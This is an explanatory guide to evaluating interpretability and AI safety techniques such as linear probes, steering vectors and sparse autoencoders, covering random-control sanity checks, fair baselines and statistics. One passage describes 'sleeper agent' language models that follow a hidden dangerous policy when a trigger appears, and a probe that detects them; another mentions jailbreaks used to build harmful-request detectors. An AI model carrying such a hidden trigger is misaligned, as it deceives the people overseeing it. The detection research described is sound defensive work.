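# How to judge whether an interpretability or AI safety technique is a real advance

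## What makes a technique an advance

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through dozens of layers and predicts the next piece of text. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down what the network learns from it, and much of what people know about these models comes from watching their outputs. Interpretability researchers also study the activations and learned weights, hoping to explain, monitor or change what a model does. Their work overlaps with AI safety research, which tries to keep capable models from causing harm and also uses many methods that don't examine a model's internals. Both fields constantly produce new techniques, which are methods for understanding, monitoring, steering or safeguarding an AI model. Somebody has to decide whether each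 one improves on what existed before.

### The techniques and what they compete with

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A researcher collects a few thousand prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, records the model's activations, and fits a weight to every number in the activation. On a new prompt the probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W contains the fitted weights, b is a fitted constant, and g turns the result into a probability. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, discusses this limitation at some length.

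Steering vectors change a model's behaviour, whereas probes only read its activations. One common recipe takes the average activation on prompts that the model refuses and subtracts the average on similar prompts that it answers, which gives a direction, v. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs (h becomes h + αv) pushes the model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the other way. The method needs no retraining and little compute, but a direction that works on one set of prompts may do little on another.

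A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the activation, z lists how strongly each entry is active, and D rebuilds the activation from z. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Researchers call the entries features. They, or another model, guess a name for each feature from the texts that activate it most, and the guess then needs testing.

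All three compete with more ordinary methods. One can tell the model what to do (prompting) or train it further on examples of the desired behaviour (fine-tuning). A person or a second model can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, advises researchers to start with the simplest methods and to design new ones only after those have failed. Its examples of simple methods include probing and steering as well as prompting and reading the written reasoning. Probing was a research frontier between 2016 and 2019 and is now a baseline that a new SAE has to beat.

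"Baseline" is a relative term for the existing or simpler method that researchers compare a new technique with. The state of the art is the best result that any known method achieves on a task under the same conditions. If a detector trained on ten thousand labelled examples scores higher than one trained on fifty, that doesn't show that its technique is better.

### Four claims in one announcement

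Someone who announces a technique may mean that it is new, that it reveals something true about the model, that it does some job better than the best alternative given the same resources and information, or that it matters for safety. Readers tend to take the announcement to mean all four.

Suppose a team trains an SAE with a sparsity rule that nobody has tried, finds a feature that fires on questions about poisons, labels it "intent to harm", and reports that it flags 90% of the harmful requests in a test set. The technique is new and the 90% figure is accurate. But when a colleague gives the model questions from a pharmacology exam, the feature fires just as strongly, so the label is wrong. The feature tracks poisons, whatever the asker intends. A linear probe, fitted in a few minutes to the same labelled prompts the team used to pick its feature, catches 96% of the harmful requests with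 no more false alarms. The model also already refuses every request in the test set, so even a perfect detector would have prevented nothing.

A technique can also be useful without explaining a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a simple detector that MacDiarmid and co-workers built in 2024 for "sleeper agents". These are models that behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a sign that the year is 2024, and then follow a hidden, dangerous policy. The detector took the average activation after a "yes" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, subtracted the average after a "no", and scored new inputs along the resulting direction. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning it would rank a random triggered input above a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. This doesn't explain how the hidden behaviour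 works, but that may not matter for a filter.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that an insight's practical success is evidence that it is true, because an explanation that survives practical use is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis that produced it. That seems right, but success doesn't establish that the explanation is true. A steering vector can produce the intended behaviour by disturbing several features at once, or through a pathway unrelated to the proposed explanation.

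People offer the least evidence when they move from a result to a claim about safety. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) separate descriptive claims (the model scores X% on a benchmark) from normative ones (the model is safe enough, or the safeguards are adequate). They find that disclosure gets worse as the stakes of the claim rise. The code, weights and test set are usually available for a standard image-recognition result, while a company's summary of its red-teaming, in which hired testers try to make a model misbehave, may describe the results in prose without giving a protocol. They write about whole models, but a technique's inventors can make the same jump from a detection rate to a conclusion about how much safer the world is.

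### Why the answer is hard to check

We can score a spam filter by counting the spam it catches and misses, but we have no such answer key for the inside of a network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compares this to clustering, where an algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups and evaluators rely on internal criteria because they have no outside reference. Its remedy is to construct cases, using tabular and time-series data, where the right explanation is known beforehand. Such tests can expose a bad method, but they leave open whether a method that recovers a planted explanation will also recover a natural one inside a large language model. Barez and colleagues also list as an open problem whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all.

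*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example of how more than one explanation can fit the same facts. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine. A researcher finds a neuron that drives the choice. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, then "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" predict the same activations on that data. Only the first explanation would mean that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. Only sentences unlike the training data, with a male nurse or a female doctor in them, can show which explanation is right.

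*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study, in 2025, showed that each was partly correct and that the two could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. Someone who had read only one of the earlier papers would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

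The other difficulty is that authors often choose their own measure of success. People use SAEs, circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) and steering vectors to steer models, but researchers usually judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much of the behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how far the behaviour shifts. An SAE can therefore improve on the quantity its training minimises without anyone learning whether it is more useful. Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools, and Orgad and colleagues were still citing him three years later. They explain the problem by incentives, since a paper can be accepted for methodological novelty alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions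 had at least one reviewer who flagged the work as insufficiently actionable.

### Three lists of criteria from 2026

In 2026 several groups tried to write down what a good result should look like. Lee and colleagues give the shortest list. They want claims to be falsifiable (a targeted test could prove them wrong), reproducible (the same mechanism turns up across runs and survives small changes) and predictive (they state in advance what will happen under new conditions). They rate four families of methods on these standards, and none meets all three. Probing gets a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. SAEs get a "no" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which route a prediction through concepts that experts chose, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. Explanations that rely on attention weights fail all three. These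 ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and several are debatable.

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead someone to make a decision, outside interpretability, that they would not otherwise have made. Their checklist has six points: define a clear goal, identify the audience, propose concrete actions, validate them empirically, evaluate in realistic settings, and measure success by the action. For the last point, they ask whether the method surpasses standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, whether it carries over to other models and settings, whether it leaves unrelated abilities intact, and whether its intended audience can use the explanation. They object to "grading on a curve", their term for comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They don't ask every exploratory study to meet all these criteria.

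Barez and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme, which has five dimensions and formulas for each. One is attribution faithfulness, which is how well the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that the named components account for. Stability is how consistent the results are across random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs. Human interpretability is how useful the explanation is to people. If they predict the model's behaviour correctly 55% of the time without the explanation and 70% with it, its utility is 0.15.

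Causal validity, the remaining dimension, has several parts. To measure necessity, researchers replace the activations of the named components with neutral reference values and compute

necessity = 1 − (performance after replacement ÷ normal performance).

If a model normally gets 80% of a task right but only 20% after the named components are replaced, necessity is 0.75, the fraction of normal performance lost. Sufficiency is the fraction of normal performance that remains when everything except the named components is replaced. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours, so an intervention that breaks the whole model scores badly. The necessity and sufficiency tests also require a comparison with random components of the same size.

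| Claim | Lee and colleagues | Orgad and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| True of the model | All three standards | Faithfulness and specificity tests | Most of the five dimensions |
| Better at a job | Outside the standards | Must beat prompting or fine-tuning | Tests whether explanations help people predict and repair behaviour |
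| Matters for safety | Outside the standards | One practical goal among several | Outside the dimensions, though safety is the survey's subject |

The three lists share a fair number of criteria. All include evidence from interventions as well as correlations, and findings that hold up when the data or the setting changes. Fazl Barez of Oxford is an author of all three papers, so this agreement doesn't come from three independent groups.

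The protocol of Barez and colleagues and the checklist of Orgad and colleagues differ most over the baseline. Barez and colleagues suggest comparing a technique with random directions, individual neurons, supervised probes and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), all of which are ways of reading a model's internals. They do complain in the same chapter that researchers neglect behavioural baselines, but their protocol's examples omit prompting and fine-tuning, so a technique could score well on all five dimensions and still perform worse than a well-written prompt. The checklist would reveal that failure, but it gives less detail on how to establish that an explanation is true. Such detail matters when the job is to certify that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour and there is no simple score to beat. This difference reflects a dispute over whether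 understanding has value apart from measured usefulness.

None of the lists sets a pass mark. Barez and colleagues concede that their thresholds may be arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources in large studies. Lan and colleagues warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence of any kind is worth as much as its likelihood ratio: how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. A result that would have turned up either way has a ratio near 1 and should change nobody's mind. The main kinds, from controlled experiment to social signal, are these:

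1. Random controls, in which researchers replace the part said to matter with something random and see whether the result survives.
2. Comparisons with well-tuned alternatives on a downstream task, meaning a practical job such as detecting harmful requests.
3. Benchmarks, which give everyone the same tasks and scoring. Many use proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for goals that nobody can yet test directly.
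4. Blind trials and attacks. In an auditing game, investigators search a model for a hidden property that others planted there; in an adaptive attack, someone who knows how a defence works tries to break it.
5. Adoption, the use of a technique by people other than its inventors.
6. Reception: comments, votes, citations, reviews and awards.

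## Tests against random and trivial controls

Random controls are the easiest of these kinds of evidence to collect. If a picture shows what a trained network has learned, the same method should produce a different picture for a network that has learned nothing. If the two pictures match, we can learn almost nothing from them about what the trained network learned, however convincing they look. Researchers can run this test without knowing the right explanation, which is a large advantage.

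### Saliency maps

The standard example comes from saliency maps for image classifiers. A saliency map is a picture the same size as the input that supposedly marks the pixels that mattered for the network's answer. The simplest version computes the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is how much the score S for a class such as "bird" would change if pixel x changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation also computes this gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan the image for local patterns), and Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map.

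Researchers have often let the visual appeal of these pictures guide the design of new methods. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the pictures depend on the network at all. They computed maps for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Then they replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back to the input until no learned weights remained, and recomputed the maps after each stage. In a separate run, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact. They compared the new maps with the originals by eye and with several similarity measures, including rank correlation, which is high when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance.

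Gradient and GradCAM maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps barely changed, even when the whole network was random. Maps like these can't help anyone debug a trained network, because they would look almost the same without the training.

With Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the outline of the bird stayed visible through many stages of randomisation, but the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately once the researchers accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. The outline survives because the method in effect multiplies a gradient by the input image. Wherever the image is blank, the map is blank too, so the object's shape shows even if the gradient is noise.

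Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they got more than 95% of them right, which is possible only by memorising them. On new images these networks did no better than guessing, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The researchers compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation stays the same, it never explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

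A convolutional network tends to pick out edges even with random weights, and Adebayo and colleagues got pictures strikingly similar to saliency maps from an edge detector, which involves no trained model. People had found the maps convincing because they expect a classifier to rely on the object in a photo, so they took a neat outline of a bird as an explanation of the model's decision.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

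The same question applies to SAEs, since researchers usually judge their features by whether the texts that activate them seem to share a theme. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised copies of them. In one copy, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they randomised the other weights but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word). A third was the model before training. They also ran a noise control in which a token got a new random vector each time it appeared, so there was no consistent pattern to find.

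To score a feature, the researchers had a language model read the texts that activated it and write a description. The model then had to use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. On the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomised copies overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised copies was wider on the smallest model.

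People argued about the result on the forum LessWrong, in a thread called *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which careless statistics made a dead fish appear to have brain activity. SAE researchers in the thread mostly accepted the numbers but blamed the scoring. One bet that, on close inspection, good SAE features from random networks would turn out much worse than those from real models. Another pointed out that the paper's example features for random models each fire on a single token. A description like "this feature fires on the word 'file'" is about the easiest kind to write and check, so it scores well.

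The thread also quotes a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The control produced many single-token features and others that the researchers couldn't interpret. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone would supply.

Heap and colleagues' data support much of this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts, but in the randomised models features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the features differed, but the score did not reflect the difference. The paper was first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new title identifies the metrics as the problem. But this defence weakens earlier claims, because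 SAE researchers had been using high scores of this kind as evidence that their features were real.

### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged.

They first trained four SAE designs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They defined 3,200 feature directions and produced each activation by adding up the active ones. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally likely to be active.

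An SAE can rebuild the data well from the wrong parts because different sets of directions can combine to give the same point. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, any two directions that aren't parallel can be combined to reach any point, so reaching it doesn't reveal which two were originally used. The sparsity penalty should narrow the choice, but in this experiment it mostly didn't narrow it enough.

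One objection is that these features switched on independently of each other, unlike real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger artificial test, criticises earlier toy experiments for this and for typically using fewer than ten features. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this test. TopK again did best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 to 0.83 between each true direction and the closest learned one, where 1 is a perfect match. The other designs scored 0.31 to 0.50, although they explained 77% to 89% of the variance.

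Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there the researchers compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B and built three baselines:

- Frozen Decoder: the dictionary directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns which to switch on.
- Frozen Encoder: random weights decide which entries switch on, while the dictionary directions learn.
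- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives the results for one common design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 features active at a time. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature to detect a concept, such as the language of a text. An example of causal editing is changing the features for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives its language as French.

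| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

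The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. It draws on two different baselines, the Frozen Decoder for probing (0.69) and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for editing (0.73), while trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Even so, SAEs with random parts came far closer to trained SAEs than most people would have guessed from the usual claims about learned features.

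The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any given feature, but that doesn't rule out partial alignment. Their stricter runs are better evidence because requiring a similarity of 0.95 with the start limits similarity with such a feature to about 0.31. At that setting, the editing score was still 0.681 and the probing score 0.637.

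#### A worked example

In the probing column, the trained SAE scores 0.721, which is 0.221 above guessing (0.50). The Frozen Decoder scores 0.692 with untrained directions, which is 0.192 above guessing. That is 87% of the trained SAE's gain, so learning the directions adds 0.029.

Even the 0.029 difference isn't statistically significant, since the scores had standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.014 over three runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the tests in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs, on one fixed SAE from the same layer of the same model. On the same kind of probing test, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable from noise. Averaging over three runs would lower that threshold to about 0.020, which is below 0.029. But the threshold accounts only for the noise from repeating the test on one fixed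 SAE, and the scores in Korznikov and colleagues' three runs varied more than that. Reporting only "72% accuracy from a single feature" would have left out the finding that training the directions added about three points, possibly none.

The editing score has a different problem. In the Llama results, one control run failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. This is probably because the score averages whether the intended fact changed with whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing gets nearly full marks on the second part. That leaves very little room for a trained SAE to score higher. If the floor is similar on Gemma, the Frozen Decoder's 0.554 is much further from 0.720 than it looks.

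Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs as a whole. They want anyone who proposes a new SAE design to train the three baselines alongside it, use several random seeds where possible, and report the gap on each metric instead of a single pass or fail. Training one SAE took them about 12 hours on a single GPU, so the extra work is modest.

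### Random vectors and flexible fits

Causal claims need random controls too. Suppose a researcher thinks one direction in a model's activations encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She runs the model on pairs of sentences, copies the activation along that direction from one run into the other, and counts how often the verb changes to agree with the subject of the sentence she copied from. The share of swaps that work is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Usually she doesn't know the direction beforehand, so she uses an optimiser to search for one that makes the swaps succeed.

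A search over enough candidates will nearly always find one that fits the data well by chance. Suppose 100 prompts have yes-or-no labels, and each of 73,728 features, as many as in Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, is a series of coin tosses. A typical feature will agree with 50 of the labels, but the best will agree with about 71. An optimiser that can adjust thousands of numbers has far more freedom to fit the labels than a search over fixed features.

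The winner falls back to about 50 on new prompts, so held-out data exposes this kind of luck. But a random direction may really respond to French text, for example, because it happens to lie near a direction the model uses for French. It would then work on new prompts too, and only a comparison with other random directions would show how easy it was to find.

*How to Report a Baseline*, a web guide to testing claims about mechanisms, describes how to compare a result with random controls. The researcher draws 100 random vectors, runs the same fitting procedure with each, and reports the mean, the standard deviation and the 95th percentile. In the guide's example, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.48 does not count as a finding if random vectors average 0.44, though that depends on the spread. A gap of 0.04 is unremarkable if the standard deviation is 0.03, but would be hard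 to dismiss if it were 0.01. The researcher also repeats the procedure on three untrained copies of the model. If they average 0.30, training accounts for the remaining 0.18. The guide's own project lists a component with an IIA of 0.48 and marks both controls "not yet computed".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal hypothesis test. The researcher applies the method to many randomised networks, scores each explanation, and computes

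p = (1 + number of random runs scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random runs).

If 4 of 99 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. With only three untrained copies, p can't fall below 0.25 even if the real model beats all of them. The paper lists several ways to randomise, including scrambling all the weights, shuffling the labels and using partly trained models. The choice matters because a method may do much better on the real model than on a fully scrambled network, yet find much the same thing in a network that has had a tenth of its training.

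### Trivial controls, unfair failures and easy passes

A control can also test a trivial explanation for a result. Researchers sometimes look for features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and label them reasoning features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a simpler explanation, that the features respond to a few words that often appear in reasoning. Inserting a few of the associated tokens into other text was enough to activate most of the candidate features across 22 configurations. For the rest, the researchers used a language model to help write counterexamples, in which the feature fired on text without reasoning or failed to fire on text with it. This is evidence against labelling a single feature a reasoning feature because it fires more on reasoning text, but reasoning could still be spread over many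 features.

Sometimes a method fails because of the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) retested Guided Backpropagation on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the object each network needed and produced different maps for a random network. In a photo with one main object, a good map and an outline fall in the same place, so they are hard to distinguish with the original test. The 2018 result still shows that the method is a poor guide on ordinary photos, but the stronger claim that its maps are independent of the model doesn't hold up.

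A trained SAE can fail a control because the metric is broken. Chanin found two SAEBench scores that, at some settings, get worse the longer an SAE trains. An untrained SAE can beat a fully trained one on those scores at those settings, so such a result isn't evidence against the trained SAE.

Passing shows only that the output depends on the model. A picture generated from a checksum of a network's weights would pass the 2018 test, because randomising the weights would change it completely, but it would explain nothing. Passing also doesn't show that the output is useful, and SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods on practical tasks.

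*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports one of the more convincing passes against a random control. The task was to match corresponding items, in areas such as formal mathematics and terms in different languages, by comparing the SAE features they activate and giving more weight to rare ones. As a control, the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same number of features (131,072) and the same sparsity. They decided in advance that the SAE had to be significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 tasks. It was ahead in 16 of 17 comparisons. On formal mathematics, the margin was 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right match comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. But the model's plain activations also beat the random encoder on every task, so they were the harder baseline.

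## Comparison with well-tuned alternatives

Beating a random encoder is a low bar, since nobody would deploy one. People who might adopt a new technique already have a method that works, usually a linear probe or a carefully written prompt, and they want to know whether switching would help. Answering that requires running both methods on the same task, and researchers can easily bias the comparison towards their own method without meaning to.

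### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, both methods need the same training data, the same access to the model and roughly the same computing budget. If one detector uses every token of a prompt and the other uses only the last, the extra tokens may entirely explain the first detector's better results.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Researchers may try dozens of settings for their own method and then run the baseline once on its defaults. If chance alone makes scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 equally good settings will look about 3.7 points better than the average one. So researchers should try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using validation data kept separate from the test data.

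Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared several kinds of probe in a setting with only a few examples of the target behaviour. They wanted the probe built on SAE features to be strong, so they used 1,024 features, since earlier work had found that gains taper off at around 512. They also tried a wider SAE and reported that it did worse. On their two main models, they trained every probe with 10 random seeds, each of which shuffled the examples differently.

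Researchers also need to test the nearest simpler version of their method, because a new technique often bundles several changes and perhaps only one of them matters. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) processes the activations before training an SAE on them, which includes removing the quieter directions. It first reports two probing benchmarks run on the processed activations without any SAE. On one of these, SAEBench, the processed activations beat the raw ones at both layers and at every size tried. If the finished SAE does well on that benchmark, the processing may account for some of the improvement.

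A method can also score higher by luck, because of which items happened to be in the test. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% on 100 items, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. If the baseline scores 80% and the new method 85%, each on its own 100 items, the standard error of the gap is about 5.4 points, which is larger than the gap. Each method would need about 460 items for a 5-point lead to reach two standard errors.

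Running both methods on the same items helps because items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their scores. If the new method fixes 15 of the baseline's mistakes and makes 10 new ones, it leads by 5 items with a standard error of about 5, which is still weak evidence that it is better. If it fixes 5 mistakes and makes no new ones, the evidence is stronger, although two equally good methods that differed on five items would produce a result this one-sided one time in 16. A larger test set can't remove the variation between training runs, so researchers also need several seeds.

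*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a comparison well. On 500 steering tasks, a LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged) scored 0.914, and a rival add-on called a shift adapter scored 0.867. The average per-task difference, shift adapter minus LoRA, was −0.047, with an interval from −0.072 to −0.021. Three seeds gave differences of −0.05, −0.06 and −0.04. The researchers chose the setting for each task using only the other 499. A reader can conclude that the LoRA is about 5% better on these tasks.

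### A toolkit and 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examines whether SAEs improve probing. If SAE features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less likely to fit noise, which should help most when the training data is poor.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, whether a tweet is happy, or whether one sentence follows from another. The probes read the activations of Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, on the last token of each prompt. The researchers tried 10 settings for each of five ordinary methods, which were logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For an SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 features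 whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression to only those features.

The "quiver of arrows" test measures how much SAE probes help someone who already has the ordinary methods and must choose a detector before seeing the test data. Researchers first train all the ordinary methods, choose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on the test data. They then add SAE probes to the candidates and repeat the process. The change in the recorded AUROC is the benefit of adding SAE probes. Counting how often an SAE probe scores best on the test data would not measure this benefit, because someone building a detector can't use test results to choose it.

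Adding SAE probes to a toolkit that selects the method with the best validation score can lower the toolkit's test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. The larger toolkit selects the SAE probe, so its test score is 0.02 lower. With balanced data and up to 1,024 training examples, the toolkit selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

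Kantamneni and colleagues expected that, since ordinary probes have little trouble when data is plentiful. They were more interested in four difficult conditions:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples, in 20 steps.
- Class imbalance: a share of "yes" examples anywhere from 5% to 95%.
- Label noise: wrong labels on up to half of the training examples.
- Covariate shift: test prompts that differ from the training prompts, for instance in another language, or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. This covered eight tasks.

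Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data is a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe instead of using the toolkit. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions, and they often did worse under covariate shift. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the prompts were translated into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

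The researchers probably favoured the ordinary probes by using layer 20, where those probes did best. A concept might correspond to a few clean features at another layer. Including several layers in the toolkit would have been fairer, though it seems unlikely to have reversed such a consistent result.

#### Early gains that vanished

The most instructive part of the study examines cases where SAEs seemed to win. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests, SAE probes won on only 2.2% of datasets. But the Anthropic team had used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, and when Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%.

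But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. When the researchers gave them the whole prompt too, with a probe that learns how much weight to put on each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The Anthropic team's baseline had used every token, but it took the maximum of each raw activation number across tokens, which works badly because a single number in an activation needn't mean anything by itself.

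The researchers also used SAEs to find faults in datasets. One feature fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. In another dataset, which mixes human and AI text, a feature that fired on punctuation led them to notice that the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They later found that plain logistic regression could also expose both problems, though the single SAE feature was still considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

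They also compared eight SAE designs released over about two years. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

The model may not have the concept "front-page headline", in which case even a perfect SAE would lack a feature for it. Kantamneni and colleagues allow for something like this. *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial test from the previous section, avoids the problem because the things to detect are the true features of the data. Logistic regression probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 there (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found), while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. A mismatch of concepts can't explain that gap, though the probes had plenty of labelled data and the test covered only the 4,096 most common features.

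### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied in more depth the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the detector's training data. They predicted that a probe on a few SAE features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and would therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the full activations.

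The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks, which are text meant to stop a model from refusing, to some of the harmful requests. They also made hard negatives by wrapping harmful text in an innocent task, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, held-out jailbreaks, and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014, and the out-of-distribution set 3,850.

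A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 SAE features fit the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the opposite of what had been predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

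To see where the loss came from, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which let it use everything the SAE preserved. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower out of distribution. The SAE was therefore discarding information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

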